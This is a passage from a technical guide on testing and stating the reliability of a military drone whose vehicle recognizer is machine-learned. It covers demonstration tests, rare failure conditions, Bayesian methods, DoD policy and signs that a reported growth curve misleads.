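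Holding back the end of a record tests whether a trend continues while conditions stay roughly the same. It is a poor test of how a recognizer will perform in new conditions. A model fitted to the drone's flights in mostly clear air could correctly predict the misses in the next 500 hours of such flights and still fail to predict how many more there would be in a smoky theater.

A more demanding test would hold back a condition instead of a period of time. The perception researchers could fit their model to errors in snow and rain, then predict the errors in fog. Faddi and colleagues' data would allow a similar test, fitting the model to one method of attack and predicting the results of the other. Repeated success would give some reason to trust the model in another unfamiliar condition, although simulated fog is very different from an opponent's new camouflage.

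The difference also matters for large fleets. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had entered work zones, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). A curve for the whole service could easily miss such a problem. Suppose a fleet has one serious failure per 100,000 miles overall. One mile in 1,000 passes a freeway work zone, where its cars have one serious failure per 2,000 miles. Work zones would cause only 5% of all failures, so the fleet's overall rate could fall month after month while the rate in work zones stayed the same.

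## Demonstrating a required level before fielding

A growth curve tracks the reliability of a design that keeps changing. Before fielding, a program normally has to freeze the design and show in a separate test that it meets the reliability requirement. For example, testers might fly a drone for a set number of hours, and the program accepts it if it fails no more than an agreed number of times.

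### A test that allows no failures

In the shortest version, a single failure means rejection. If the failure intensity is constant, a drone with an MTBF of M gets through T hours without failing with probability e^(−T/M). Planners want a drone that falls just short of the requirement to have only a small chance of passing. Setting that chance to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, gives

T = M × [−ln(1 − C)]

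For the 65-hour requirement in the earlier planning example, 80% confidence takes about 105 failure-free hours, 90% takes 150 and 95% takes 195.

The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a system that misses the requirement. Testers often set it at 20%, which is equivalent to 80% confidence, according to Roltsch (2025), in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a system that meets the requirement, and it is very high when a test allows no failures. A drone with a true MTBF of 81 hours, 25% above the requirement, passes the 105-hour zero-failure test only 27% of the time. A drone with a true MTBF of 130 hours passes only 45% of the time. A 514-hour test that allows up to five failures has the same consumer's risk, and the 130-hour drone passes it 79% of the time. A program that can't run a 514-hour test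 has to build a drone much better than the requirement calls for, or accept a high chance of failing the test.

A test at an 80% confidence level would pass an inadequate drone at most 20% of the time. This doesn't mean that a drone that passed has an 80% chance of meeting the requirement, because that chance also depends on how likely the drone was to meet it before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction for self-driving cars.

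The formula has no term for conditions either. The recognizer averages 100 hours between misses in clear air but only 2 in smoke. It has a 35% chance of flying 105 clear hours without a miss, and such a pass would be decent evidence about clear-air missions but no evidence about smoky ones. A pass also applies to only one version of the software, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, so it doesn't carry over to a retrained recognizer.

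### Requirements that no test can reach

The test hours needed grow in proportion to the required MTBF. The testing is manageable for a drone that may fail every few days, but not for an airliner's controls. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions, or an MTBF of about 10 billion hours. A single copy on test would take 1.14 million years, on average, to fail once, and 10,000 copies tested together would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

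Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also checked whether growth models could get around this. They used data from an experiment that measured a program's failure rate as its bugs were removed one at a time, and they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that rate. The line implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed to reach the required level. Even if the failure rate kept following the line, finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

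In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* reached a similar conclusion about growth models, long tests of a finished system and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not enough.

A rule of thumb conveys the scale of the problem. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50%, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain. If every failure intensity seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance of surviving t more hours is

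n / (n + t)

By this formula, a drone with 105 failure-free hours has a 91% chance of completing a 10-hour mission without a failure but less than a 10% chance of completing 1,000 hours.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the best-known calculation of this kind for learned systems in 2016. Human drivers in the US were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. Estimating their death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour.

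Fleets are much larger now. At the same pace, the 3,067 cars in Waymo's 2025 recall would drive 275 million miles in five months and 8.8 billion in 13 years. But a fleet of that size is already in service, so its mileage comes too late to inform the decision to field it.

### Too few hours and the wrong hours

All these results concern sample size, which limits tests of engines and radios as much as tests of recognizers. A program can solve that problem with more test hours if it can afford them, but more hours under the same conditions won't show how often the system fails under others. For example, 10,000 hours over summer desert would give testers a very precise estimate of the failure rate there but no data on the failure rate over snow.

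Hardware also meets conditions that nobody tested. Engineers can often work out what will happen there, because physical performance tends to change gradually and for known reasons. For example, the ideal power a drone needs to hover is inversely proportional to the square root of the air's density. If it needs 500 watts at sea level, it needs about 551 at 2,000 meters. A straight line between those points gives 526 watts at 1,000 meters, and the physics gives 525. In general, the error of a straight line between two test points a distance h apart is at most

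Kh²/8

where K is the greatest curvature (the second derivative) in between. For hovering, aerodynamics supplies K.

Nobody has an equivalent for a recognizer. Suppose it finds 98% of trucks from 100 meters up and 96% from 300. The straight line predicts 97% at 200 meters, but if the training images came from two collections, one flown at each altitude, the true figure could be much lower. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), gives a similar example in which a model trained on dry and wet roads has no sound basis for handling a damp one and might arbitrarily treat it as either.

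The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that comprehensive testing of a system with many possible states is feasible only if testers can describe its performance envelope well enough to interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them. It acknowledges that machine learning lacks the underlying theory that would make this possible, and that small changes in the input often cause "chaotic changes" in behavior.

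Physical systems can also change abruptly. Wings stall, and a joint can survive every vibration frequency except one, but engineers know about stall and resonance and can calculate roughly where to look. A recognizer's miss rate, averaged over many scenes, may also change quite smoothly with altitude or smoke, but testers can learn that only by flying at the points in between, so they can't skip those points by assuming smoothness. If ten factors matter and each has three levels, there are 59,049 combinations, which would take about 9,800 hours to fly at ten minutes each.

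### Ten conditions or ten thousand

Testers have to discover the conditions they can't calculate in advance, and how well that works depends on how many there are. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument with two imaginary self-driving cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). Both meet a dangerous surprise every million miles on average. The first car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring every 100 million miles, and the second has 100,000, each occurring every 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing would expose each of the first car's surprises about ten times, but only 1% of the second car's. Fixing everything found would nearly perfect the first car but only increase the second car's average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

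The same arithmetic works for drones. Take two that each fail 0.01 times per hour, one because of 10 conditions and the other because of 10,000, all equally likely within each drone. Engineers fix every condition perfectly as soon as it appears. If there are N conditions, the expected failure intensity left after T hours is

0.01 × e^(−0.01T/N)

| Test hours | Intensity with 10 conditions | Intensity with 10,000 conditions |
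|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 0.0037 | 0.0100 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.0037 |

After 1,000 hours, the MTBF of the drone with 10 conditions has risen from 100 to 272 hours, while that of the drone with 10,000 conditions is still about 100. The second drone needs a thousand times as much testing to make the same progress, although its engineers were just as fast and their fixes just as good. Before the fixes began, the two drones were equally likely to pass any demonstration test, so a pass can't be used to tell which one can improve.

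This matters only if the requirement is high. Both drones already exceed a 65-hour requirement, so a program could reasonably field either. With a 250-hour requirement, only the 10-condition drone is a realistic candidate.

Real conditions are not equally likely. Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics* (2020) gives a rough rule that the most common 10% of unusual situations cause 90% of the problems. A drone whose failures follow this pattern can have a very encouraging growth curve. Suppose ten common conditions together contribute 0.009 failures per hour and 10,000 rare ones together contribute 0.001. The MTBF rises from 100 hours to about 215 after 1,000 hours of testing and to almost 1,000 after 10,000. It then almost stops rising, because the failures from common conditions have been fixed and nearly all of those from rare conditions remain.

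The argument assumes that each fix cures only one condition, but a developer could fairly object that training on one netting pattern may help with others. If the 10,000 conditions formed ten families of 1,000, and fixing any member cured its whole family, the second drone would improve exactly as fast as the first. The main dispute is therefore how far a fix generalizes, which programs can measure by testing retrained weights on conditions less and less like the new examples. The evidence from cars is mixed at best. Koopman warns in a 2026 essay that retraining may not cure even the case it was meant for, citing a school district's unsuccessful effort to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

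### Estimating what nobody has seen

The discovery function in Crow's extended growth model is the rate at which testing reveals new failure modes. It has the same form as the failure intensity in the Crow-AMSAA model. As Groebel explains in a draft guide on ReliaWiki, if engineers stop the test at each new mode and fix it permanently, every failure is a first occurrence, so the failure curve and the discovery curve are the same.

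The discovery rate is useful because it equals the combined rate of occurrence of all the conditions not yet seen. Analysts can estimate it without assuming a power law by dividing the number of conditions that have occurred exactly once by the test hours. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, and it works because if most of the observed conditions have occurred only once, many others have probably not occurred yet.

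For the 10-condition drone, 1,000 hours should reveal about six conditions, of which 3.7 on average will have occurred just once. Dividing 3.7 by 1,000 hours gives 0.0037 per hour. The other drone should reveal ten conditions, practically all of them once, which gives 0.01 per hour. Both estimates match the intensities in the table, so testers can use a log of repeats to distinguish two drones that they couldn't tell apart by failure count. They have to keep recording each condition every time it occurs, even after engineers have fixed it. With only about ten events, any single estimate will be rough.

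The exponent of the discovery curve, β, has a similar meaning. The curve follows a power law if the number of conditions with a rate above r is proportional to r^(−β), so a β near 1 implies a great many rare conditions. If new conditions keep appearing at a steady pace, fixing them one by one is likely to bring little benefit.

The estimate is valid only for the conditions that the test sampled. Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics* describes a self-driving test car that had trouble in Australia because its distance estimates assumed that animals keep their feet on the ground, which hopping kangaroos do not. The car's discovery rate elsewhere could not have included kangaroos, however many miles it drove.

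Clustering also distorts the estimate. As Koopman notes, a blizzard affects every vehicle in an area at once, and novel-looking pedestrians appear together on Halloween. Several months without a surprise can precede a day with twenty. The count of surprises also depends on how the scoring board separates one condition from another, and it leaves out any truck that the drone missed and nobody else noticed.

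A system could still fail often even if testing has stopped turning up new conditions. If 1,000 hours pass without a new condition, the 95% upper limit on the rate of unseen conditions is 0.003 per hour, or one failure every 333 hours. When a car has gone a million miles without a surprise, Koopman advises concluding that further driving has become a poor way to find surprises, not that none remain.

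### Simulation and faster testing

Simulation lets testers repeat and vary dangerous situations, but only those that someone has built into the simulator. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a campaign of 10 billion simulated miles, built from 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. Of the kinds of event that happen on average once per 100 million miles, the recordings would miss about 37% and the road tests 90%, and simulating more miles would not add the missing ones.

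A program that relies on simulation therefore has to assume that the simulator predicts real outcomes and that its scenarios include everything that matters, in roughly the right proportions. Some of the necessary data can come from ordinary vehicles carrying the same sensors, which saves resources. For example, a crewed aircraft could film winter scenes before the drone is ready to fly.

Running tests faster than real time has a similar limit. Roltsch describes automated scripts that put 5,000 hours' worth of transactions through an information system in 25 hours, but recommends against verifying a requirement with the result alone, because finding hidden defects depends on the inputs and the load. Likewise, a recognizer can process a year of video in a day, but the test covers only the conditions that the cameras filmed.

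Deliberately stressful testing is more promising for conditions that people can name. If 5% of encounters in use involve smoke, testers can raise the share to 50% and correct for it afterward. Each result gets a weight equal to its share in use divided by its share in the test, which is 0.1 for smoke and 1.9 for clear air. In 10,000 encounters, the recognizer should miss 250 vehicles in smoke and 5 in clear air. The corrected average is

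(250 × 0.1 + 5 × 1.9) / 10,000 = 0.00345

the same as under normal conditions. The smoke estimate now rests on 250 misses instead of 25, so it is much more precise.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. It requires knowing how common smoke is in use. If the true share is 20%, the average miss probability is 0.0108, three times the calculated figure. The smoke in the test also has to resemble the smoke in use, and the estimate omits any condition that nobody thought to stage. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such methods typically need a validated simulation model, detailed data or a fully specified prior belief.

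### Counting what engineers already believed

Programs usually have some evidence about a system before its demonstration test, and Bayesian methods combine that evidence with the test results. Roltsch compares alternatives for information systems, most of them Bayesian, and reports that they shorten tests by 40% to 60%. The danger is that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, the probability distribution that describes what the assessor believed beforehand. The assessor may have chosen that shape for mathematical convenience.

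Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger by asking for less. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favorable answer. With no failures, the worst case puts the remaining probability just above the required rate p, where it is hardest to rule out. For small rates, the failure-free exposure needed for confidence C is

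n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND problem, with a goal of driving 100 times more safely than humans. An assessor who was 90% sure the goal had been met would need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. One who was only 10% sure would need 476 million.

Suppose the drone's requirement is 65 hours, its goal is 650 hours and the program wants 95% confidence. The ordinary test then takes 195 hours.

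| Prior confidence in the 650-hour goal | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 54 |
| 50% | 213 |
| 10% | 371 |

So the method saves time only if a program has good reason to be confident beforehand. For conventional systems, that confidence comes from understanding why the design works. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that systems with learned components may not qualify, because engineers can't explain in the same way why learned behavior works. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing confidence on simpler safety subsystems that can stop a car and don't rely on learning. The drone has no obvious equivalent to protect against a missed truck, since a simple backup that could spot the truck would make the recognizer unnecessary.

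High scores on earlier image tests can't make up for a lack of demonstration flights in snow if the images, like the flights, come from summer desert. Combining the two sets of results increases confidence in the system's performance in the desert, but not in snow.

Conservative methods can account for a move to new conditions. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is enough to support the safety claim there, and the company wants to operate in another city. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, no more driving is necessary. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the car needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% certain, and another 170 million if the assessor is 80% certain. The same figures apply to a new software version that is probably no worse than the old one. Even with a very large record, a small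 doubt about whether conditions are comparable can therefore require much more testing.

Failures also increase the amount of testing required. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim of a rate 20% better than the human one would take 79 billion miles under the conservative method and about 5 billion under the classical one. Salako and Muhammad show that logs that don't separate false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The standard calculation also treats test outcomes as independent, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends it to tests that may be correlated.

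Fielding a system gradually can reduce the evidence needed beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that needs assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime but only 100,000 in its first year, when few copies exist. With strong prior assurance, 10,000 hours of testing could be enough for that year, and each year's operation would then provide evidence for the next. Koopman and Wagner propose fielding cars on a reasonable expectation of safety and then investigating every near miss, instead of waiting for crashes. A drone program could start with a few aircraft in familiar terrain and expand as it accumulates operating records. This works if new conditions arrive slowly enough for engineers to respond, but an opponent would try to prevent that.

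## Writing the reliability claim for a system with learned parts

A program office has to state a system's reliability in at least three documents. The requirement sets the level, the test plan explains how the program will measure it, and the test report gives the result to the people who decide on fielding. For a conventional drone, all three can use one MTBF with a mission length and a set of conditions. That number leaves out too much for a drone with a recognizer, and current US policy doesn't settle what should replace it.

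### What current policy asks for

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. It focuses on supervised learning, which was used to train the drone's recognizer, and for now excludes generative AI. A program's test plan must include model metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. The program must also withhold an independent test set from the developers and set criteria that trigger new testing after fielding.

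Manual 5000.101 never mentions mean time between failures and uses the word "reliability" only in passing. The only growth it calls for is growth of the independent test set. Its glossary defines "reliable" AI as having well-defined uses, being tested and assured within those uses, and producing consistent and accurate outputs. That definition provides something like an operating envelope, but no probability or time period. The companion manual on test plans still requires programs to have a reliability growth strategy, but Manual 5000.101 doesn't explain how to connect such a strategy to precision and recall.

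The arithmetic of the connection is simple once the analyst knows how often the drone meets vehicles. Recall is the share of vehicles that the recognizer marks, and precision is the share of its markers that are really on vehicles. With r vehicles an hour,

misses per hour = r × (1 − recall)

false markers per hour = r × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

With ten vehicles an hour, 99.655% recall and 90% precision, the recognizer misses 0.0345 vehicles an hour and places about 1.1 false markers an hour on bushes and sheds. Over a desert with as many bushes but only one vehicle an hour, it still places about 1.1 false markers an hour, so its precision drops to 47%. If a contract requires 90% precision without stating how common vehicles are, the choice of test range can decide whether the drone passes.

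The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI warns that evaluating the reliability of machine-learning systems will typically be more complicated than tracking and projecting an MTBF, because their errors are unpredictable in both timing and size. According to the guidebook, programs will have to define new metrics and keep the whole history of a system's reliability data. It also recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from the average. This is sound advice, but the passage on reliability names no metric to use instead of the MTBF. It also goes too far in claiming that software defects don't fit traditional failure-rate models, because analysts have been fitting such models to software since the 1970s.

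Autonomous weapons face a stricter rule. According to the same guidebook, a Pentagon directive requires a review before formal development starts. Reviewers must verify that the program has plans to establish the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including possible adversary action.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends "autonomy performance growth curves". Testers choose metrics such as major failures, losses of control or incorrect decisions, plot them over time as they would for a reliability growth curve, and use the trend to estimate when the system will reach a suitable level. In 2015, the National Research Council declined to support this use of growth models without comprehensive validation. The guidebook cautions that most of the models don't account for environmental changes, but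 its section on the curves offers no way to correct for them, which takes most of the effort when the system is a recognizer.

Neither guidebook is binding. Both state that later editions will follow, and the manual is due for an update as test methods mature, so a program should check for newer versions before quoting any of the three documents.

### Measures of learning since 2016

In 2016 a Pentagon workshop asked for measures of learning similar to reliability growth models, but only a few attempts followed. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) listed ten challenges for testers. One was that systems that keep learning after fielding need periodic retesting, along with models that predict how further learning might change them. The survey found researchers working on four groups of methods, none of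 which measures growth: mathematical proofs about software, instruments for observing a system's internal decisions, adversarial testing and run-time monitoring.

Ellis (2019) applied growth modeling more literally, training a classifier and modeling its accuracy over successive passes through the training data. In a talk the same year, Gula and colleagues, including Ellis, presented growth modeling as a framework that defense testers already knew and could use for autonomous systems. An accuracy curve of this kind shows how training is going, but an analyst can't convert it into failures per hour or per mission, because a pass through the data is not operational exposure. Faddi and colleagues' later experiment with an attacked and retrained classifier comes closer to test-analyze-fix.

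The September 2025 guidebook comes closest to an official answer on how to write this claim. But its curves track failures of the whole system, so they don't show how much of an improvement came from the system's learning and how much from engineers' repairs.

### A divided claim for the drone

Until someone validates a measure that suits both kinds of component, a program can divide the reliability claim. It can report a growth curve and MTBF for the hardware and conventional software, and use separate measures for the recognizer.

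Pan and colleagues provide a usable template they call a reliability case, a written argument under seven headings. They recommend completing it before giving a system more autonomy. The table below fills it in for the drone and adds rows for severity and configuration.

| Element | Hardware and conventional software | Recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Fly the route and send video | Mark every vehicle in view |
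| Operating envelope | −10°C to 40°C, moderate wind | Clear air, smoke or fog, below 300 meters, no snow |
| Failure definition | An abort, or no video for ten seconds | A vehicle in view with no marker for one second, or a marker on something else |
| Severity classes | Lost aircraft, abort, degraded video | Miss near friendly troops, other miss, false marker |
| Metrics | MTBF, with a growth curve | Miss rate in each condition, false markers per hour |
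| Test evidence | Growth test, then a test of the frozen design | Encounters with vehicles unknown to the developers |
| Configuration | Aircraft model and software release | Weights, threshold, camera and image software |
| Monitoring | Failures per flight hour | Audits of recorded video |
| Limits and expiry | Retest the parts that a change affects | Retest everything after any change of weights |

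A claim can follow the template and still be weak. Pan and colleagues filled it in for the California disengagement data, where what counts as a failure depends on the test drivers' judgment. Their version also has no row for configuration, even though the data span two years of software updates and they insist elsewhere on evidence for the exact configuration in use.

For the recognizer, the metrics row needs a table of its own:

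| Condition | Encounters | Misses | Observed miss rate | 90% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.22% |
| Smoke | 400 | 20 | 5% | 6.7% |
| Fog | 30 | 0 | 0% | 7.4% |
| Snow | 0 | | | No claim |

Fog has the best observed rate but the worst upper limit, because the sample is only 30 encounters. Reporting only the observed rates would mislead readers about fog. A convoy under identical netting should count as one encounter.

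Working backward from the claim helps to fill in such a table. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019) does this for autonomous systems in general, starting with the properties a program wants to assure and moving to the arguments, evidence, measurements and finally instruments. For the drone, calculating a miss rate in smoke requires a count of the vehicles that nobody marked, so testers need a record of every vehicle's location that doesn't come from the drone, such as data from satellite trackers on the test trucks. They need to plan for this record before the test, because they probably can't recover the data afterward.

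The test plan should also show how likely good and bad systems are to pass. Slides from the Institute for Defense Analyses (2016) describe a new section in the Pentagon's guidebook for test plans, which emphasizes operating characteristic curves. These plot the chance of passing a test against the system's true reliability. On the curve for the earlier 514-hour test, a drone with an MTBF of 65 hours has a 20% chance of passing, and one with an MTBF of 130 hours has a 79% chance. Testers can plot a similar curve for the recognizer, using encounters in place of hours. If they stage 100 independent encounters in smoke and allow seven misses, a recognizer that misses 10% of vehicles has a 21% chance of passing, and one that misses 5% has an 87% chance.

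### Which version, and for how long

The configuration entry should identify the weights installed on the drone. Developers often compress a network to fit a small processor, and the compressed version may behave differently from the original. Under Manual 5000.101, evaluators should consider this effect. The entry should also give the version of the failure definition, since Pan and colleagues want every reported rate tied to a versioned measurement specification.

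Retraining the model ends the reliability claim immediately, because the new weights can cause errors where there were none before. A new camera or image-compression setting should also end the claim, because it changes every input. A new threshold is less serious if the program can recalculate the results from saved scores.

The world can also change while the drone stays the same, so the claim needs a numerical trigger for suspending it. Suppose analysts audit recorded video each quarter until they have found 1,000 vehicles in clear air, and count how many the recognizer missed. At the claimed miss rate of 0.1%, they should expect one miss. The program could suspend the claim whenever they find four or more. If nothing has changed, four or more misses will occur by chance in about 2% of quarters. If the miss rate has quadrupled, the audit has about a 57% chance of detecting it in any given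 quarter. A larger audit would detect it sooner, and the program can decide in advance how much delay it will accept.

### From two claims to one mission

A commander will still want to know the chance that a mission succeeds. Suppose a mission lasts two hours and brings 20 encounters, and success means no hardware or software failure and no missed vehicle. If the drone's hardware and conventional software have an MTBF of 200 hours, they get through the mission 99% of the time. The simplest calculation for the recognizer raises its success rate on one vehicle to the twentieth power:

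Clear air: 0.990 × 0.999²⁰ = 97%

Smoke: 0.990 × 0.95²⁰ = 35%

If one mission in 20 takes place in smoke and the rest in clear air, the average is 94%.

Each multiplication assumes independence, but some of these assumptions are riskier than others. When combining the hardware and the recognizer, the analyst can bound the result without assuming independence. If two parts succeed with probabilities a and b, the chance that both succeed is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of the two. That gives 97% to 98% in clear air and 35% to 36% in smoke. Dependence between the hardware and the recognizer can have little effect here because the hardware rarely fails. The analyst still has to use hardware figures for the right condition, since ash might clog the motors. Each failure must also be counted only once, so a truck missed because of a cracked lens is recorded as a hardware failure and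 not as a recognizer failure.

Raising 0.95 to the twentieth power is much riskier, because it assumes that the recognizer misses each vehicle independently. If the 20 vehicles travel in four convoys of five, and the recognizer finds or misses each convoy as a whole, the chance of missing none in smoke is 0.95⁴, or 81%. If they form a single convoy, it is 95%. With a 5% miss rate, the chance can therefore be anywhere from 36% to 95%, depending on how the misses cluster. Because it can't be calculated from the miss rate alone, the program should count the share of test missions with no misses, or at least record which misses occurred together.

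Counting the operator as a backup carries the same risk as adding a second recognizer. Suppose the recognizer misses 5% of vehicles in smoke and the operator, watching the same video, overlooks 10% of vehicles on average. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both will miss 0.5% of vehicles in smoke. But if the operator overlooks 60% of the vehicles that the recognizer missed in smoke, both will miss 3%, six times as many.

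### One number or a table

A single system-level MTBF is practical because officials can compare it across programs, write it into a contract and reject a drone that falls short. The 94% average for the two-hour mission above corresponds to an MTBF of about 32 hours. But in clear air the drone does as well as one with an MTBF of 67 hours, and in smoke it does no better than one with an MTBF of 1.9 hours.

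A single target can also distort the design. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook gives the example of a chemical attack detector whose developers earn incentives for a high probability of detection. Training then penalizes missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. A recognizer could have the same problem if its contract covers only misses.

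A table by condition avoids these problems but is hard to enforce. Suppose the contract sets a limit in each of ten conditions, and a good recognizer has a 90% chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, it passes all ten only 35% of the time. The contractor will reasonably object, and the program may respond by allowing a second attempt wherever the recognizer fails. That protects the user less, because a bad recognizer with a 20% chance of passing one attempt has a 36% chance of passing at least one of two.

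A compromise seems better than either extreme. The contract could fix the mix of conditions, such as 5% smoke, and require one system-level figure calculated from the table using that mix. Nobody could then improve the figure by flying in better weather. The contract would also set binding limits in the two or three conditions that matter most, with separate limits on misses and false markers. The report would include the remaining conditions without a pass mark. For the drone, one limit might be a miss rate of at most 10% in smoke, shown with 80% confidence on vehicles the developers have never seen. The program would still have to choose the mix, which may differ from the conditions an enemy creates.

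### Scoring abstentions and human takeovers

Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when an AI system recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or asks for human review instead of inventing a conclusion. This makes sense for a maintenance assistant, because a technician who gets no answer can look in the manual. It suits the drone less well, because a truck the drone doesn't mark may be gone before anyone looks.

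Suppose the drone has a monitor that can label a patch "uncertain", and it meets 1,000 vehicles in smoke. The recognizer marks 900, labels 70 uncertain and misses 30. The operator confirms 50 of the uncertain ones in time to act. The program could report any of these success rates:

| Treatment of the 70 abstentions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them all as successes | 97.0% |
| Leave them out of the calculation | 96.8% |
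| Count those that the operator resolved in time | 95.0% |
| Count them all as failures | 90.0% |

The third is the best measure of the mission, and the fourth describes what the recognizer can do alone. The first two can be gamed, because a recognizer that labeled everything uncertain would score 100% under the first rule and have no score under the second. The report should therefore give the number of abstentions next to any success rate. The failure definition should also limit how many requests the drone may send per hour, including those about patches with no vehicle, since an operator who gets one every minute will soon stop looking carefully.

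A handover to a backup can itself fail. The February 2025 guidebook tells testers to verify that a monitor detects when the learned model is undependable, that the switch to a backup is timely, and that a human backup isn't fatigued or slow to respond. In the Austin school-bus case, a tester could fairly count the Waymo car's question to its remote assistant as a success for the software, but the car still passed the bus.

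When a human takes control without being asked, testers should replay the event and judge what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a self-steering drone flies 1,000 hours. Operators take over 12 times. Eight of these takeovers prevent a failure, and four are unnecessary. Two other failures happen because nobody intervenes.

- The drone alone failed ten times, once every 100 hours.
- The drone and its operator together failed twice, once every 500 hours.
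- Takeovers occurred once every 83 hours, which measures workload and not reliability.

All three belong in the report. The 500-hour figure applies only while each drone has an operator's full attention. If the program later plans for one person to supervise four drones, the 100-hour figure is the safer starting point. Replays involve judgment, so a cautious board would count doubtful takeovers as necessary.

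### Signs that a reported curve misleads

An official who receives a rising growth curve for a system with learned parts can check it without redoing the analysis.

The official should start with test conditions and ask for the share of encounters in each one, quarter by quarter. If the share with smoke fell from half to a twentieth, the apparent reliability growth may reflect only easier test conditions.

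Failure definitions can also change unnoticed. Suppose a drone loses track of vehicles 40 times in 1,000 hours, and 25 of those losses last between one and two seconds. If the board starts counting only losses of more than two seconds, the MTBF rises from 25 to 67 hours. Rescoring the old incidents under the new rule reveals the change, if the program kept the recordings.

A chart that shows failures without operating hours can suggest that reliability is improving when it is getting worse. If the drone fails 20 times in 400 flight hours one quarter and 10 times in 150 hours the next, the number of failures halves, but its MTBF falls from 20 hours to 15.

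Pooling test data from different versions of a model can make a new version look more reliable than it is. If version 3 failed 9 times in 900 hours and version 4 has failed 5 times in 100, the pooled MTBF is 71 hours, but version 4, which is on the drone today, averages 20. The remedy is to mark every change of weights on the curve and count each version's failures separately, even though the counts will be small and the intervals wide.

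The least obvious sign is that new types of failure keep appearing at a steady rate. Suppose the drone fails 20 times in its first 500 hours and 10 times in the next 500, so its MTBF doubles from 25 to 50 hours. If eight failures in each period were of new types, the improvement came entirely from fewer repeats, and new types are still appearing at 0.016 per hour. Even if engineers had perfectly fixed every type they had seen, the drone would fail about once every 62 hours, and its MTBF can't rise much beyond that until new types appear less often. The report should therefore plot the count of new failure types beside the growth curve.
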